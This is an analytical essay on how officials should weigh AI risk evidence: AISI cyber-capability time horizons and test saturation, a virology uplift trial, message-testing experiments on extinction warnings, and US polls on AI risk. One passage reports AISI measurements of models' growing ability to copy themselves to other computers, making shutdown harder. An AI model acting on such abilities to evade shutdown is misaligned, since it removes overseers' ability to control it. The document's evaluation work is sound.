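AISI tracks progress with a *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. It estimated that under its test conditions Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and in May AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

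The two estimates soon lead to very different horizons. Starting from 16 minutes, a doubling time of 8 months gives a horizon of about 45 minutes after a year, and one of 4.7 months gives about 94 minutes. After two years the gap is more than fourfold. AISI warned that its curve was not a prediction, but a department that sets a three-year budget has to assume some pace. A department that used the November estimate would have been planning for attackers that improve much more slowly than the February estimate implied.

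AISI also underestimated how soon models would pass its own tests. It spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, told the Guardian. AISI's measurements were sound, but it misjudged what the next model would do, so the word "calibrated", which supporters of capability-based warnings often use, describes the measurements better than the forecasts.

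A reassuring result can go out of date just as fast. In April a minister could truthfully have said that Mythos Preview had failed the simulation focused on industrial systems. AISI had cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office systems. Anyone who left out that caution would have had to correct the statement the following month. Dating every result and promising to report the next one would protect both the minister and the adviser.

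### Tests that reach their limit

The longest task AISI used to estimate time horizons would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. By May, Mythos Preview was completing all six every time, even though AISI limited the computing available for each attempt. Without that limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. METR, a research non-profit that makes similar estimates for software work, had the same problem that spring. It said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and in June it did not consider its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

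When a model passes every task, testers can only say that its ability is at least what the hardest task requires. AISI listed other sources of doubt, including that it had timed human experts on only a few of the longest tasks. Its trend depended little on any one model, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn. METR's results for software implied 4.2 months. An official can therefore be fairly confident that progress was fast up to that point, but much less confident about how capable the strongest models are now.

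In December AISI said that its Zero Energy results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair description of what the models can do, since bigger budgets or a human helper might improve their results, but not of the danger to a typical organisation. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results do not reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on, as in public use. Help Net Security adds that nobody was responding to alerts and that the network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services on which most organisations depend. Haigh, however, thought the network might be more secure than many real ones. The test could therefore overstate or understate the danger, and no one has measured which of these differences matter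 more.

Such qualifications often disappear in the news. The Jakarta Post reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, but that was its fastest run, and the median was 15.4 hours, about three times as long. Mathur described Zero Energy as a "small, weakly defended" network with stronger security controls, which confuses AISI's hardest test with the one from April. An official who relies on press summaries may get a wrong figure whose precision makes the mistake harder to notice.

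### When the finding is reassuring

Testers sometimes look for a danger and do not find it. A randomised trial published in 2026 examined whether AI helps untrained people do difficult laboratory work with viruses. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other only the internet. On the core laboratory task, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, against 6.6% of the other group.

The trial had 153 participants, so the percentages amount to four successes with AI and five without. Numbers this small are compatible with AI nearly tripling a novice's chance of success or cutting it by three-quarters. The trial found no sign that AI helped, but it could not rule out a substantial benefit. It is still valuable evidence against the claim that AI had already made such work easy for anyone, because we would then expect many more than four successes.

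A few months earlier, AISI had reported a more alarming finding: non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI than with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The two findings can both be true, since writing a workable plan is different from carrying it out in a lab. An adviser who mentions only AISI's finding makes the danger look nearer than the evidence warrants, while one who mentions only the trial reassures officials with results from models that companies have since replaced.

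Whether an adviser gains trust by reporting a null result depends on what the official suspects him of. Suppose, as in the worked example, that she is 60% sure he is reliable and thinks there is a 50% chance that AI helps novices. Reliable advisers get the answer right 90% of the time, so they report no effect half the time. She thinks unreliable advisers are alarmists, who report no effect only 20% of the time. If he reports no effect, her trust rises to 79%. If he reports that AI helps, it falls to 48%.

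If she suspects him of selling AI instead, she may expect unreliable advisers to report no effect 80% of the time. Her trust then falls to 48% when he reports no effect. An AI company therefore gains little credibility by announcing that its model doesn't help criminals, while a campaigner known for warning about AI could gain a lot by reporting the same thing.

The evidence from real people is weaker than the arithmetic. Research on scientists who present both sides of an argument suggests that audiences credit them with more expertise, but presenting both sides is not quite the same as reporting a null result. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) lists building trust as one purpose of sharing tested evidence, but this shows only what the government intends. Burnham read out AISI's "highly uncertain" and still relied on the letter, so the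 open admission of doubt did not destroy his confidence in the institute. However, he is only one official, and AISI is part of his own government. Reporting null results probably does earn some trust, especially for people whom officials suspect of exaggeration, but this evidence is too weak to promise that it will win over a sceptical minister.

### Systems that do not exist yet

Officials can learn little from tests of present models about the systems that worry people who warn of extinction. AISI acknowledged in May that its evidence did not show how the pace of progress would change or when AI would reach any particular threshold. Its test of Mythos Preview also shows only what the model can do on request, because AISI told it to attack the network and gave it access. Those who warn of extinction fear that a very capable system will do harm nobody requested, and a model's score on a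 hacking test provides almost no evidence about that risk.

Some tests bear more directly on loss of control. The institute's 2025 report also covered whether models can copy themselves to other computers, which would make a system harder to shut down, and it found rapid improvement. Measurements like these could warn officials that models are developing some of the abilities that a loss of control would require, but they could not show that a loss of control will follow. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely and someone who expects it can both find the same results consistent with their view.

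### Remedies that may be too small

The most natural response to a hacking test is better security. Passkeys, tested backups and faster patching are worth having however dangerous AI turns out to be, but they would do very little to stop a company from building a system it could not control. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has the same limit, because it would place duties on data centres and providers of essential services to protect them from attacks, not to decide which models developers may build.

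Burnham's proposals for developers address the larger danger more directly. He wants people to be able to step in when AI goes wrong and independent experts to check how companies manage the risks. None of this is binding yet. Khan (2026) objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "principles are not laws" and noted that the government had not confirmed any new legislation on AI. Burnham hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 but acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. The day Burnham spoke, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, which was the company's own decision.

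Britain has put money and legal force mostly behind its response to dangers that testers can measure, while its response to loss of control is still a set of proposals. This may be the right order, because a government can justify a law on reporting cyber-attacks by pointing to attacks, and a mistaken law of that kind does limited damage. But if the larger danger of losing control is real, ministers may feel that they have dealt with AI when they have addressed only its effect on computer security.

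Advisers can reduce this problem by linking each test to a stronger measure in advance. For example, a government could decide now that if a model defeats a network with a competent security team on duty, developers must get independent approval before training a more capable model. Officials who doubt the extinction scenario could accept this rule because it requires nothing of developers until a model passes the test. It would also give officials a planned response to that result, beyond expressing concern. However, the rule works only if the test result comes before the danger, and AISI expected Zero Energy to last for months.

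## Experiments that test AI risk messages on the public

Campaigners who want governments to regulate AI also need voters' support, and they have begun to test which warnings work. The results look contradictory. Some researchers find that an extinction warning leaves people more worried, while others find that people consider it the least compelling message.

### How a message test works

In a *message test*, researchers show people different wordings and compare the responses. The most reliable kind is a survey experiment with a *control group*, whose members read nothing or something neutral. Because people are assigned to groups at random, the groups differ only by chance in age, politics and existing worries, so any large gap between their answers probably comes from the text.

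The researchers also choose an *outcome* to measure, such as how likely people think a disaster is, whether they support a law, or whether they sign a petition. The *effect size* is how much the text changed that outcome. On a scale from 1 to 5, an effect of 0.3 means readers scored 0.3 points higher on average than the control group. This would happen if, for example, the text moved 30 of every 100 readers up one point and did not change the rest.

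One message can change more people's beliefs about AI than another and still persuade fewer people to act. In a hypothetical experiment with three groups of 1,000 people, 200 people in the control group think AI could cause extinction and 250 sign a petition for regulation. Among people who read an extinction warning, 300 think so and 270 sign. Among people who read about chatbots harming children, 200 think so and 330 sign.

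Small tests often miss real effects. If a quarter of the control group signs a petition, researchers need about 1,250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a message that raises the share to 30%. Finding "no significant difference" between groups of 25 is therefore very weak evidence that a message has no effect.

### Jobs and children against extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) advises campaigners to talk to the public about jobs and children instead of extinction. Its authors accept that AI might cause extinction and object only to leading with that risk. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and their co-authors work at the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

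An online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The survey used quotas and weights to match the population. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling, a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Messages about jobs ranked first on average, messages about children also did very well, and messages about existential risk came last.

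The computer randomised which messages appeared together, but every respondent chose from the same pool and there was no control group. Nobody measured whether a message changed anyone's opinion. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but respondents only compared messages and did neither.

MaxDiff scores are relative, so some theme has to finish last even if all 18 messages would have worked. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action", but their data support only the narrower claim that Americans found the extinction messages less compelling than the others.

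The abstract of their paper calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A theme's score also depends on the three sentences that represent it. One mental health message was written as a story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It scored so badly that it pulled down the whole theme, which would otherwise have scored about average. A different set of extinction messages might have scored better or worse.

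Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the score was low because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. The survey did not test these explanations. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion by depicting a nuclear war. They argue that the film worked because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, whereas AI has no such precedent. This is plausible, and it suggests that an extinction warning could become more persuasive after a serious AI accident.

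Even the winning theme, jobs, may not lead to political pressure. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, has since run a randomised trial on mobilisation, described in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong. In March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

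This is better evidence on mobilisation than a ranking, because the researchers assigned people to texts at random and recorded something they did. However, the essay doesn't give signature counts for each group, so an extinction score of 14 could mean almost no effect or a modest one. Social Change Lab planned eight conditions in its funding proposal for the experiments, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If the British trial used eight, each group had about 430 people, enough to detect a rise in signatures from 25% to about 34% but not a much smaller one. The top and bottom of the index are probably in the right order, but the order in the middle is less certain.

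Anger was the only emotion that predicted whether participants acted. The researchers did not experimentally vary anger, so campaigners can't conclude from this result that making people angry would lead them to act. People who already cared about an issue may have been both angrier and more willing to act.

The essay also compares about 300 people at a London protest against extinction risk in February 2026 with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. That comparison is weak because signing a petition takes much less time than marching, and the townspeople were objecting to a building near their homes.

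Some campaigners try out messages in discussions before they pay for a large experiment. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in which an American research firm had people turn a dial to rate a script as they listened. In the second round the firm replaced a weak argument with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better, particularly with liberals. Conservatives worried more than liberals that China would use advanced chips against the United States. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unconstrained, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Small groups without random assignment cannot show how common these views are, but they can reveal objections that a questionnaire would miss. The groups met before Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, so they cannot show how people now respond to warnings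 like his.

None of these tests compares the extinction framing with the capability-based one. The alternatives to extinction were mostly jobs, children and the environment, and no group read a test result such as a named model breaking into a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. The theme closest to a capability warning was weapons of mass destruction, which did moderately well with Trippenbach's respondents and best with Trump voters and the oldest people. A campaigner can use the results to choose a leaflet, but they give an adviser little help in choosing between a p(doom) estimate and a test result.

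### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Critics of the 2023 extinction statement argued that it drew attention away from harm that AI was already causing. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made this case in *Scientific American* and also complained that too much AI research comes from companies or industry-funded academics. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

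In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in content.

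Extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, the headlines also raised belief in AI's capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points, the opposite of what would happen if they distracted people from such harm. In the third, that rise was 0.12 points, which could have been due to chance.

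Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them were false, a standard 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives on average, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests.

One result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after the adjustment this narrowly missed statistical significance. In the larger third experiment the rating rose by 0.11, and the reported figures imply a true change between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. This is fair, but their paper's title makes a stronger claim. The third experiment had no British participants, so it cannot show whether the fall in the second came partly from British readers.

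In every group in the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the two as about equal in impact if they happened. Someone who took the question literally would surely rate the impact of human extinction far above that of job losses. Participants may have found it hard to imagine an outcome they thought unlikely, or the ten-point scale may have been too short to separate the two. Either way, an extinction warning relies on people taking the size of the harm seriously, and these ratings suggest that many do not.

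In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that public discussion of current and future AI risks "shouldn't be 'either-or'". That seems right for individuals, since worrying about extinction does not make a person less able to worry about bias.

A government has less room than an individual to attend to several risks at once, because ministers have a limited number of bills, staff and hours. A survey experiment cannot show how they divide them. In its review of research on AI's risks, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social, economic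 and environmental harms less visible.

British policy offers a little evidence on whether extinction warnings draw governments' attention away from present harms. When the AI Security Institute stopped working on bias in 2025, the minister cited security, so extinction warnings were not the immediate reason in this case. A proper test would compare funding and parliamentary time for present harms before and after major extinction warnings, though the arrival of products such as ChatGPT would complicate any comparison.

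### Longer texts and a live audience

Researchers have also tested messages shorter and longer than five headlines. In an American survey, Brewer and Wilson and their colleagues told some people in a single sentence that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of those people, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no message and 59% of those who read a hopeful one. Pictures of menacing film robots had no effect by themselves.

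Another team surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024, randomly assigning them to read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, a similar article on its risks, or only a short definition. The risk article covered subjects such as serious errors, surveillance, jobs and education, but not extinction. On seven-point scales, people who read it expected AI's effects on daily life to be 0.80 points worse, but their support for federal regulation was only 0.21 points higher.

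Readers of the article about risks also became less inclined, by 0.22 points, to believe that science overcomes problems and more inclined to think that it creates new ones. The question was not about trust in scientists, but the result might still concern an adviser who needs the public to believe in technical safeguards. These figures are harder to interpret because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to skip, so the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they read.

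Noah Wilson described a much smaller pilot in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many users work on AI risk. He randomly assigned 100 people to read one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risk, 25 to each. One listed experts' concerns, another explained how AI could take its goals too literally, a third used an analogy for superintelligence, and the last told a story about humans gradually losing control. Reading took three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and about 80% said they were more supportive of regulation.

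Wilson's design cannot support his conclusion that brief reading can shift opinion considerably. He asked people how the text had changed them, which invites them to report a change, and he had no comparison group that read an unrelated text. Twenty of the participants were his friends and relatives. The medium effect size he cited as evidence that the texts worked measures how much the four texts differed from one another, and those differences were small enough to be due to chance. The story about gradual loss of control had the highest average, so it is a sensible candidate for a larger test.

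The most intensive message reached the most sympathetic audience, about 180 people who went to a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026 to hear Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

Kestin and Soares polled the audience at an event anonymously, before and after, and matched the answers of 89 people. The poll adapted the AI Impacts question about extinction or permanent disempowerment and asked people to assume that companies would continue largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who had heard little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described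 experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments rather than from social pressure in a room full of worried people. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the reported average rise is too large. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Attendees' median estimate was already about 50%, ten times that of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, so the result may not apply to an ordinary audience, let alone a committee of legislators.

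Estimates rose at Harvard despite the counterarguments. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an automated summary, describes a test by AI Impacts with about 570 people. But when these participants read arguments for AI risk together with counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimates of existential risk than raised them. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of only 1.3%. The change also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button. Much of the difference from Harvard is probably due to an author answering the objections there in person, before an audience that had come to hear him. Officials usually hear objections from rival experts, so the AI Impacts test is closer to their experience.

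What people think AI is may affect how they respond to these warnings. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a survey experiment in which participants explained AI in their own words before and after reading a definition. Some began by describing it as a sentient, autonomous entity. The two most effective definitions made people more likely to see AI as something that detects patterns in data and less likely to see it as conscious. A person who thinks AI has to be conscious to be dangerous might dismiss an extinction warning as science fiction, so it could help to define AI briefly before giving the warning. Experiments would need to test whether the definition makes the warning more convincing or just makes AI sound harmless.

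### Do the results conflict?

| Test | Participants | Outcome | Result for extinction messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans, all choosing from the same messages | Which messages seem most and least compelling | Lowest average of six themes |
| Social Change Lab, as described in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* | 3,467 Britons, random assignment | Willingness to act | Lowest, at 14 out of 100 |
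| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons, random assignment | Ratings of AI's risks | Belief in catastrophic risk rose, with no consistent change for present harms |
| Wilson | 100 people, random assignment to four texts but no control group | Participants' own account of how they changed | 79% said they were more concerned |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a book event, before and after | Estimated chance of extinction or disempowerment | Mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |

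Most of these results are compatible. An extinction warning can make people think a catastrophe is more likely and still be the message least likely to make them act. Hoes and Gilardi measured belief, while Social Change Lab measured willingness to act. Both findings would hold in the invented example with three groups of 1,000 people.

A poll from the summer of 2026 found the same gap between belief and priority. In it, 27% of American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

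Messages about jobs came first in the American ranking but scored only 58 out of 100 in the British trial, well behind messages about environmental harm. The American test had no environmental messages, which might have beaten jobs there too. The two countries also differ. The focus groups suggest that people can be moved by a message about their jobs without seeing it as a reason to sign anything.

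It is still unclear how much an extinction message increases action compared with no message. This matters to a campaigner who believes the danger is real, because she may prefer a message that raises signatures a little and also informs people about extinction to one that raises signatures a lot on another subject. A randomised test could settle this if it compared a control group, an extinction message and a capability-based message, with at least 1,250 people in each group, and counted signatures on a real petition. Researchers should also ask participants how much they trust the speaker, since none of these tests measured whether an extinction warning reduces the speaker's credibility.

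### The radical flank effect

An extinction message that persuades few people directly might still help other campaigners. Sociologists use the term *radical flank effect* for the influence of a movement's extreme members on support for its moderates. The effect is positive if an extreme group makes a moderate one look reasonable, and negative if the public comes to dislike both.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group can raise support for a moderate group in the same movement, in two online experiments published in 2022 with 2,772 participants in total. Willer and Feinberg had also run the experiments on dire climate warnings. Participants read about a moderate group in a movement, such as animal rights, and about a second group that was either moderate or radical. The description of the first group stayed the same, but people supported it more when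 the second group was radical, because the first group seemed less extreme by comparison and they identified with it more.

Radical tactics, such as destroying property or using violence, produced the effect, but a radical agenda pursued by ordinary means did not. Most people who warn that AI could cause extinction use conventional methods such as open letters, books and interviews, so the experiments give little reason to expect that a 50% p(doom) will make a request for independent testing look modest. It still could, since a frightening probability is different from a radical agenda and the experiments did not test one.

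Evidence from real campaigns is mixed. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway around London. Researchers who surveyed the same Britons before and after found that people who became more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation. But the survey had no control group, so other news that month may have contributed. Other researchers have found that extreme actions can alienate people from a whole movement, including its moderates, or provoke governments to repress it.

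No published experiment seems to have tested the radical flank effect with groups that campaign about AI, and anecdotes are a poor substitute. At a White House briefing in March 2023, for example, the letter calling for a pause got a more serious answer than the prediction that everyone would die. But the reporter had asked about the letter first, so the prediction cannot have made the letter look moderate. The effect could also be negative, if people apply the "doomer" label to experts whose warnings are much milder.

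Researchers could adapt Simpson's design fairly easily. Every participant would read about a moderate group that wants independent experts to test new models before release. Each would also read about a second group that either holds similar views, thinks extinction is nearly certain and wants a permanent ban, or has blockaded an AI company's offices. If support for the moderate group rose only after the blockade, extreme warnings would do little to help moderate advisers. If support fell after the extinction claim, moderate advisers would have a reason to distance themselves from people who make that claim.

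## What opinion polls tell officials

Officials see opinion polls far more often than message tests. Pollsters ask people what they think without first giving them a warning to read, so a minister can learn from a poll how many voters share a worry but not what caused it. In the autumn of 2026, an American official looking for the share of the public that thinks AI might end humanity could have found five accurate figures: 17%, 33%, 37%, 63% and 73%.

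### Agreement, concern, judgement and votes

A person can agree that AI might threaten humanity, feel concerned about it, judge the risk to be high, or choose a candidate because of it. Agreeing with a statement is easy, and some people agree with almost anything an interviewer reads out. Officials learn more from expressions of concern, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can reasonably be very concerned and still not call the risk high. Voting on the issue means putting it ahead of prices, health care and everything else on the ballot.

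An issue's *salience* is how important people consider it relative to other issues. Elected politicians care most about salience, because a voter who worries about AI but votes on the price of food will not vote against a politician for ignoring AI.

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), holds several of these attitudes at once. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill nearly everyone, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Many pollsters would count him as worried about humanity's survival, but nothing he said suggests that this worry would decide his vote for senator. Researchers who study fear appeals also predict this kind of helplessness when people see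 a threat and no remedy.

### Where the gap between 73% and 33% comes from

On 30 September 2026 Quinnipiac University reported that 73% of Americans in its national poll were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post between 9 and 13 October. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

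Most of this 40-point gap comes from which answers the pollsters added together. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 73% combines 38% who were "very" concerned and 35% who were "somewhat" concerned. The Ipsos figure includes only people who chose "high risk". An official who compares only the strongest answer in each poll will find a gap of 5 points.

The remaining 5 points may also come from wording, since "could potentially threaten" is an easier claim to accept than a high risk of extinction. Part of the gap may be chance. The Ipsos poll had a margin of error of 2 points, or 2.8 for questions it put to half the sample. If Quinnipiac's margin was about 3, the two polls could differ by up to about 4 points even if public opinion was the same.

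A poll for Politico shows the same effect within a single question. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% moderate.

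| Poll | What people judged | Strongest answer only | With milder answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% "very" | 73% "very" or "somewhat" |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain" | 37% including "significant", 63% including "moderate" |
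| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% "high" | No figure published |

Landymore (2026) based the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* on the widest count, although more than a third of the people in it had called the risk only moderate. Landymore also reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

The Ipsos poll also found a 40-point gap that wording cannot explain, because people judged several dangers on the same scale. While 33% saw a high risk of extinction, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The figures were 65% for job losses, 62% for losing the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54% for rising inequality. Majorities in every party saw a high risk of hacking, the danger that government testers measure most often.

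People may have had likelihood in mind when they called a risk "high". Gruetzemacher and colleagues, including staff of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, asked 400 registered American voters to rate the likelihood and the impact of 18 AI risks separately. Voters thought existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones but considerably more harmful, which is consistent with taking extinction seriously while thinking it improbable.

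It is also possible that many answers express a general feeling about AI. In the Ipsos poll, about as many people saw a high risk of extinction (33%) as saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier (34%), which chatbots already do for many users. Officials should not take the 33% to mean that a third of the country expects human extinction.

### Misuse and machines acting alone

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Of those polled, 52% chose humans using AI and 33% chose autonomous agents. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

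The question made people who feared both dangers pick one, so an official could easily misread the result as a finding that only a third of Americans fear AI acting by itself. In mid-September, CBS News asked about each danger separately. Its *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using AI models to harm others.

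### What people want done

In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed the idea. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, paid for their own poll of 2,140 adults in late September (AP-NORC Center, 2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A similar share said the same about protecting workers, but only about half did about promoting innovation.

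People agree less on how far to slow AI down, and their answers depend on the options pollsters offer. When Politico offered two, 48% chose to pause development because AI is already "good enough", and 31% chose to continue because of the benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four, 47% preferred to slow down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Some of Politico's 48% would probably have chosen a milder option if Politico had offered one. A minister who uses the Politico poll to support a moratorium will probably hear opponents cite Quinnipiac's results.

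In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% bad. The rest were unsure or did not answer, so nearly a third of the public may have no firm view that a campaign could appeal to.

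Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that voters polled in December 2025 were split over who should make the rules for AI, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues included international bodies among the answers, more than half of the voters they polled chose them. Either result could mislead an official who did not know which answers the poll offered.

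### Party differences

Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans in every 2026 poll that reports both, but how much more depends on the question. The table groups people by their 2024 vote in Politico's figures, and by the party whose candidates they support in the 2026 congressional elections in those from Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). The share who consider AI's risks very serious comes from an Economist poll in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

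| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of extinction (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico) | 70% | – | 60% |
| AI's risks are "very serious" (Economist/YouGov) | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| Pause development (Politico) | 58% | – | 44% |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 80% | 66% | 54% |
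| AI is very important to my vote (Pew) | 54% | – | 34% |

Trump and Harris voters are equally likely to be among the most frightened. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down Politico's poll answers and finds 17% of each in the "almost certain" group. The voters differ mainly in the "significant" group, which contains 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters. More Trump voters wanted a pause (44%) than wanted to continue (40%), although the president opposes slowing down.

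A partisan gap on AI regulation may partly reflect opinions of Trump. In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues asked whether the government should strictly regulate AI, and 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed, a gap of 12 points (*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 2025). In October 2026, Ipsos asked whether the federal government was doing enough, and the gap was 26 points, with the Republican share again at 54%. Democrats answering the Ipsos question were also judging a Republican administration.

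### Polls that campaigners pay for

Groups that want a particular policy often commission polls to show officials that voters want it too. The AI Policy Institute, an American non-profit that favours "a more cautious path", did this in June 2024. According to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. The only advantage it gave for speed was being first, and it did not mention other possible benefits, such as new medicines.

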